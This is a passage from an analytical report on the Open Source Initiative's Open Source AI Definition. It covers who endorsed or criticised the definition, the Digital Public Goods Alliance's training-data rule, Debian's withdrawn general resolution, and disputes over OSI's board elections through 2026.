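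The next day Nordhaug (2024), in *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods*, announced that the alliance planned to keep requiring open training data. One reason was that the alliance had just decided to admit only datasets with fully open licences, and an easier rule for AI systems would have undermined that decision. She also wanted more time to study data sharing and to hear from people in poorer countries before considering exceptions.

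The alliance carried out the plan. Mirón Torres (2025), in *AI systems as digital public goods*, sets out the resulting requirements:

- the datasets used to train, validate and test the system, under licences that meet the Open Definition, a standard for open data and content;
- the code and the model's architecture, under OSI-approved licences;
- the parameters, on terms that conform to the Open Source Definition;
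- documentation of the data and the model, and an account of how the developer tested for bias and other risks.

Mirón Torres calls these rules compatible with OSI's. They are compatible in that a developer can satisfy both, but the alliance's data rule is much harder to meet. A hospital that described its patient records without publishing them could call its tumour-finding model open source under the OSAID, but the alliance would reject it. The alliance would also have to reject Pythia, another endorser's best-known model, because its dataset includes material without an open licence.

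The requirement was still in force in June 2026, although the alliance was reviewing it. A report commissioned by the Asian Development Bank had recommended describing degrees of openness and allowing controlled access to sensitive data. In response, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) admitted in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs* that the rule excludes some useful systems, but they opposed relaxing it before developing ways of governing sensitive data that might justify a change.

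This harms the alliance less than it would harm OSI. Developers can still call a model open source if it fails to get onto the registry, whereas OSI is trying to settle who may use that name at all.

### Zacchiroli's compromise

Stefano Zacchiroli had voted in his working group to require the training data, but he endorsed the definition even though it lacks that requirement. He explained why in November 2024, posting as "zack" in *Comments on "OSI board AMA at All Things Open"* on the Linux news site LWN.

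He wrote that once it was clear OSI would not require the data, he argued that it should either use separate terms, such as "open weight" and "open source", or add a level from one to four according to whether the data was open, public, obtainable or private. He regretted losing that argument too, but he thought the definition was "better than nothing" given the state of the industry, and expected it to help with coming regulation.

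He also had a tactical reason. Meta and other companies were lobbying regulators to accept their own, looser idea of open-source AI, and he thought they would enjoy watching their opponents fight each other. He also thought the data question was too complicated, legally and philosophically, to judge a definition simply by whether it required data.

He mentions none of these regrets in his statement on OSI's list, which gives no sign that he had wanted a different definition. Writing for the source-code archive Software Heritage, he says users of compliant systems trained on its collection will "enjoy full transparency on how they were built", and he looks forward to further versions of the definition. The transparency claim is fair for those systems because Software Heritage's collection is public.

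### How independent the support was

Eight of the 13 individuals on the launch list had served in the working groups whose votes shaped the definition: Lu, Harerimana, Barbosa, Ezeani, Hwang, Osborne, Makati and Zacchiroli. Four of the 21 institutions (EleutherAI, LINAGORA, DINUM and the Accra group) also had people in the working groups. LLM360 and the Open Infrastructure Foundation supplied reviewers for the trial.

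Two endorsers, LLM360 and EleutherAI, also had models that passed. LLM360 had certified its own model, and most of the reviewers of EleutherAI's Pythia were EleutherAI staff. EleutherAI had the more direct interest in the data rule, because Pythia depended on it. None of the companies behind the four models that failed (Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Mistral) endorsed the definition.

Three of the endorsing institutions had staff on the OSI board that approved the definition. *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (Brockmeier, 2024) identifies board member Sayeed Choudhury as the director of Carnegie Mellon's open-source program office, which is on the launch list. Thierry Carrez worked for the Open Infrastructure Foundation, and Gaël Blondelle for the Eclipse Foundation. The board had asked for evidence of outside support, and some of it came from the employers of these three members. OSI is also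 a partner in an AI forum that Carnegie Mellon leads, and the Open Source Initiative's *Driving Open Source forward* lists a collaboration with Eclipse on AI policy soon after the launch.

People who spend months on a text usually end up supporting it, and understand it better than anyone else. OSI had chosen its method so that the people who build and use AI would write the definition, and it would be odd to discount their support because they did. There is also no sign that board members pressed their employers to sign. Eclipse's executive director and the Open Infrastructure Foundation's chief operating officer signed for their organizations.

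Taking part in the process did not guarantee support either. Only 15 of the 32 working group members appear on the launch list or the July 2026 list. The share ranged from two of eight in the BLOOM group to six of ten in the OpenCV group. On its page about the process, the Open Source Initiative names 26 organizations whose people joined in a personal capacity, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and Creative Commons. Only three of the 26, the Digital Public Goods Alliance, Mozilla and EleutherAI, are named on the launch list.

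The overlap makes the list weaker evidence, though it is no sign of bad faith. The board wanted to know whether the people affected by the definition accepted it, and OSI largely listed people it had recruited to help write it. Those who were in neither the working groups nor the trial, such as Narayanan, Kapoor, Liang and the European business associations, provide better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor left no statement on OSI's list. Liang was waiting for concrete examples, and the German association thought the data had to be available.

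## Who withheld support, and what they did next

An organization's absence from OSI's list is weak evidence of its position. Most absent organizations have said nothing in public, and some companies told OSI that they had no time to settle on an official position. Few organizations rejected the definition in their own name, but the Free Software Foundation (FSF) and Meta did, for opposite reasons. Most of the other well-known critics spoke as individuals.

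### The Free Software Foundation

The FSF, the US non-profit that leads the free software movement, began writing its own criteria for machine learning in May 2024. In October, before OSI released version 1.0, the FSF announced that these criteria would require the software, the raw training data and the scripts that process the data to give users the four freedoms. Zoë Kooyman, its executive director, told Cassel in late November that this view had not changed.

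The FSF's rule is stricter than the open-access compromise on OSI's forum because it requires that people be free to change the data and pass it on, not just download it.

The FSF still accepts that there can be "valid moral reasons" for withholding data, such as patients' privacy. It considers a medical model with private training data nonfree, but says using it could be "ethically excusable" if it does a specialized job vital for society, such as diagnosing disease. So the FSF and OSI could both approve of a hospital keeping its patient records private and doctors using its tumour-finding model, but they disagree about what to call the model.

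### Critics who spoke for themselves

Three days after the launch, *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (Kuhn, 2024) called for OSI to repeal the definition. Bradley Kuhn is a policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US non-profit that supports free software projects. The Conservancy published the post on its blog, but Kuhn wrote it in the first person and presented the views as his own.

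His main objection is that the definition requires too little disclosure and licensing of training data for the public to reproduce the scientific process of building these systems. He blames OSI's decision that at least one existing system had to qualify, which he thinks gave too much influence to companies that would profit from the label.

Kuhn considers public, freely licensed training data the ideal, but doesn't know whether anything less would be unacceptable, and expects the best minds to need at least a decade to find out. Free software had been in wide use for at least twelve years before anyone wrote the Open Source Definition. He therefore wanted OSI to republish the AI definition as "recommendations". He also asked where the painters, novelists and musicians had been during the drafting. No group representing them was on the launch list.

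When critics said OSI had rushed the definition, OSI replied that companies and regulators would otherwise define the term themselves. Kuhn answered that OSI never secured a trademark on "open source" and so could not stop Meta from using the words. His argument addresses the concern about companies well but is weaker on regulators, who can adopt a definition whether or not anyone owns the term.

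Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition and co-founded OSI, thinks AI never needed its own definition. He told Cassel that OSI should have published a procedure for applying the original one to both the software and the training data, which he regards as source code. He sees no problem even with systems that keep learning, whose "source code" grows all the time. But the original definition requires the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program, so his procedure would still have had to settle the disputed question of whether that form includes the training data.

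He also feared that a special definition for AI would set a precedent. Someone might next write a "Commercial Open Source Definition" that left out the rights companies find troublesome, and eventually each company might have its own definition.

Tom Callaway and Julia Ferraioli, who both work on open-source strategy at Amazon Web Services, objected to the lack of a data requirement. Callaway accused OSI of damaging "every established understanding" of open source to attach the brand to a "bigger tent". Both spoke for themselves rather than for Amazon. Amanda Brock, chief executive of the non-profit OpenUK, wrote on LinkedIn that she disagreed with OSI's approach, and that most of the senior open-source engineers she had spoken to agreed with her. That is weak evidence about engineers in general, since people who agree with Brock may be more likely to discuss it with her.

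Stephen O'Grady, an analyst at the research firm RedMonk, rejected the whole project, writing shortly before the launch that the term "open source" neither can nor should be extended to AI. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a post on OSI's forum, reports that he saw problems both in leaving out the training data and in requiring all of it, partly because the datasets are so large. It notes in response that AWS already hosts Common Crawl's huge collection for free. That addresses the size of the data, but no change to the data rule would resolve his objection to using the term for AI at all.

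The security expert Bruce Schneier called the definition "terrible" in November 2024. FOSS Force, an open-source news site, quotes his complaint that it allows "secret training data and mechanisms". The definition does let developers keep training data private, but it requires them to publish the complete code for training and running the system.

Sam Johnston, whose recount had embarrassed OSI on its forum, started a petition against the definition and wrote a Q&A for journalists. He stressed that OSI's board, not its members, had approved the text, and that no director claimed expertise in AI. He also told Cassel that the open-source industry had already rejected the definition, "including the Free Software Foundation and Debian". He was right about the FSF, but Debian had taken no position.

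### The large AI companies

The Verge's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024) reported that Meta's Llama models did not qualify and predicted a clash between OSI and the company. Meta said that it disagreed with the definition and that open-source AI had no single definition. The article's headline is misleading, because the OSI definition only requires developers to describe their training data.

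Meta's dispute with OSI is about licensing as well as training data. Llama 2 would have failed the definition because of its licence, even if Meta had published every document the model was trained on. To win Meta's support, OSI would have had to drop both the data rule and the freedom to use a system for any purpose, which it has required of software since 1998.

Google and Microsoft did not endorse the definition either, but that does not mean they opposed it. Kuhn thought Microsoft was too close to the project because its subsidiary GitHub had been the "Thought Leader" for OSI's first series on AI.

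Companies have since taken up the less demanding cause of open-weight models. In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) notes that scores of businesses have come out in support of these models, and links to a page on Microsoft's website. A company that calls its model "open weight" is using the correct name for what it releases, as OSI wanted.

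### Debian's withdrawn resolution

Debian's view matters because OSI based the Open Source Definition on the Debian Free Software Guidelines. In October 2024, shortly before version 1.0 came out, Mo Zhou asked his fellow Debian developers in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* whether they needed to hold a formal vote, called a general resolution. Without a vote, the team that admits software to Debian's archive would have to judge each model separately.

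Zhou compared a model with a program that shows pop-up advertisements. Anyone with the source code can delete the advertisements and rebuild the program. He argued that if a model starts putting advertisements in its answers, only the company that holds the training data can find the cause and remove it. This goes a little too far, since others can train the weights further to suppress the behaviour, though they would struggle to show that they had removed it completely.

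He circulated a draft in February 2025. In April, he asked the mailing list for the five sponsors that a resolution needs before discussion can start, and he got eight. The discussion opened on 21 April, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025).

Under Zhou's proposal, a model released under a free licence but without its original training data or training program would not comply with the DFSG, so Debian could not include it in "main", the part of its archive that makes up the free operating system. The proposal left open whether the "non-free" section could carry such models. An appendix, *Related Efforts for Reference*, acknowledged that some of the excluded models might meet OSI's definition. If the developers had voted yes, Debian and OSI would have applied conflicting standards to the same files.

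Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May 2025, before any vote. He wrote in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was "underprepared" and that a vote would give a less convincing result. At first he wanted his option back on the ballot if a rival proposal found enough sponsors at the last minute. Another developer, G. Branden Robinson, advised him to withdraw it in the normal way, and Zhou replied that he was doing so.

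On the same day, Hartman withdrew a competing proposal, which had too few sponsors, in *Withdrawing my option* (2025). He wanted to make it harder to "accidentally have a vote we are not ready for", and he apologized to Zhou, who had spent months on the work. Debian lists the resolution as withdrawn.

Zhou had more than enough sponsors to continue when he withdrew, and he left open the possibility of returning when developers were better prepared. His withdrawal doesn't mean Debian accepted OSI's definition.

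As of December 2026, Debian has not voted on whether a model without its training data is free software. Its August 2026 vote on AI, *General Resolution* (2026), had eight proposals on the ballot and concerned whether contributors may use language models in their work for the project. The developers rejected a ban, according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, and left the rules on DFSG compliance unchanged.

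### The 2025 board election

Kuhn had announced in his blog post that he would run for OSI's board on the single issue of repealing the definition. He ran in early 2025 with Richard Fontana, a Red Hat lawyer and former OSI director, on a platform that had grown to four demands for reform. Fontana was an unusual ally for people who wanted a stricter definition that required the data to be published, because he had raised a legal objection on OSI's forum to an open-access rule.

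OSI polled its affiliated organizations and its individual members separately. The results were advisory because the existing board makes the final appointments. FOSS Force's *OSI's Roster of Board Election Candidates Doesn't Include Faraone* reported that OSI left Luke Faraone off the list of candidates before voting began and stood by its decision.

A larger dispute followed over the board agreement, which sets out how directors must behave. *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* (Kuhn, 2025) says that after voting had closed, OSI gave candidates 47 hours to sign, before telling them who had won. Kuhn says no previous election had worked this way. He also says Fontana had asked about this at the candidates' orientation, and that Tracy Hinds, then board chair, had confirmed that only winners would need to sign.

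OSI then left three candidates, including Kuhn and Fontana, out of the count. In *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025), OSI explains that two had not signed "the current board agreement" and that the third had returned it after the deadline. OSI's statement and the title of Kuhn's post can both be true if he signed something other than OSI's current agreement.

| Poll | Seats | Candidates counted | Ballots | Empty ballots | Winners |
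|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | 2 | 4 | 48 | 1 | Carlo Piana, Ruth Suehle |
| Individuals | 1 | 5 | 159 | 11 | McCoy Smith |

Piana, who kept his seat, had moved the board's resolution to adopt the definition.

OSI can reasonably expect directors to sign a code of conduct, but asking for signatures at two days' notice, after voting had ended, is much harder to defend if the chair had told candidates that they could wait. OSI's announcement does not address that part of Kuhn's account. In a review published that April, however, OSI concluded that it should have checked candidates' eligibility before voting began, and it planned to ask future candidates to sign an agreement when they were nominated. This comes close to admitting that Kuhn was right about the timing, although OSI did not say that it had been wrong to exclude anyone.

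The published figures do not show how much support there was for repeal, because OSI released a count of the ranked ballots that left out the three candidates it had excluded. Some of the 12 empty ballots may have come from people who ranked only those candidates, but OSI doesn't explain them. If supporters of repeal had won, the two new directors would still have had to persuade most of a board of about ten, which had approved the definition with no votes against.

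### No election in 2026

On 16 January 2026, the board decided not to hold that spring's election, with only Josh Berkus voting against. Deb Bryant, OSI's interim executive director, had proposed this for three reasons, according to the Open Source Initiative's *2026-01-16 Board Meeting* (2026). Only one of the three employees who used to run the elections still worked there, which increased the risk of mistakes. OSI was also about to hire a permanent director, who would find it difficult to start just as the board changed. Finally, public elections had not achieved what OSI introduced them for.

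Bryant was blunter in public, writing in the Open Source Initiative's *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026) that the elections had too often caused confusion and "diminished trust", partly because people reasonably expected the results to be binding. She called the elections "performatively democratic while being gameable" and said they represented only a small group. In 2025, 207 ballots were cast, which supports her point about the size of the group.

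One person in the forum thread about the update disagreed that the last election had gone badly. They had noticed only minor procedural problems, none of which would have changed the outcome, and thought the staff had acted in good faith. They also thought OSI had failed to explain to candidates and voters what the board is for. If so, better explanations might have been enough.

When OSI cancelled the election, critics of the definition lost their most visible way of challenging it, but there is no good evidence that this was why OSI cancelled it. OSI had real practical problems, and the minutes also record that it was running short of money because a Sloan Foundation grant was late. But Bryant cited complaints about the 2025 election as a reason for the change. Many of those complaints came from people who thought OSI had kept its critics out, so cancelling the next election was unlikely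 to reassure them.

The board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) asked a working group to recommend, by September 2026, a new way of choosing directors. The group collected opinions through the *OSI Governance Survey* (2026). *Evolving How OSI Is Supervised* (2026), an update from the group that OSI published on 2 December, calls for transparent governance that fits OSI's bylaws and the needs of the wider open-source community.

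### The definition two years on

OSI has talked about revising the definition but has not done so. At a conference in October 2025, OSI speakers were due to report on recommendations to the board for "clear and actionable steps" towards an updated version, according to All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025). OSI held its first salon on the definition on 21 October 2026. It invited people from universities, companies, governments and civil society to examine the definition's impact and shape its "practical application", according to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salon* (2026). Version 1.0 was still the current text in December.

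Kuhn had predicted that once companies relied on version 1.0, OSI would find it almost impossible to tell them that their systems no longer counted as open source. His prediction is untested because OSI has not tried to tighten the rule.

OSI's position on data has not changed either. In September 2026, Steen-James wrote that open-source AI comes with "either the training data or a detailed account" of how its makers built the dataset. To show why this is better than open weights, she described a study in which researchers added new information to the training data of Ai2's OLMo model and observed how the model memorized or forgot it. She wrote that the study was possible only because OLMo is open-source AI.

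But the researchers needed the full training dataset and snapshots of the model from different stages of training, and OSI's definition requires neither. The same study could be impossible with another model that fully meets the definition. Steen-James's example shows the benefits of openness well, but it supports the critics' rule better than OSI's.

Brock and Perens, the best-known critics, both still opposed the definition when FOSS Force (2025) interviewed them about its first year. Perens observed that OSI had wanted to reduce openwashing but still named it as the problem in its own anniversary report. He added that most AI vendors, especially Meta, had not accepted OSI's authority. His second point is stronger than his first, because openwashing might have been worse without a definition. Neither point shows that a stricter definition would have worked better, since a company that ignores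 OSI could ignore that one too.

None of the critics named here is known to have endorsed the definition since, and no endorser is known to have publicly withdrawn. Three names from the launch have since disappeared from OSI's list, but without an explanation, their absence doesn't show that they withdrew their support.

Mozilla has moved somewhat away from OSI's approach without abandoning it. In August 2026 its president, Mark Surman, promoted a framework that he had written with many co-authors and that describes openness separately for data, code, weights and documentation. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, he praises the framework because it "stops treating 'open' as a single switch you flip on or off". OSI's definition, by contrast, classifies a system as either open source or not. Surman does not mention Mozilla's endorsement of that definition, which came with reservations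 from the start.
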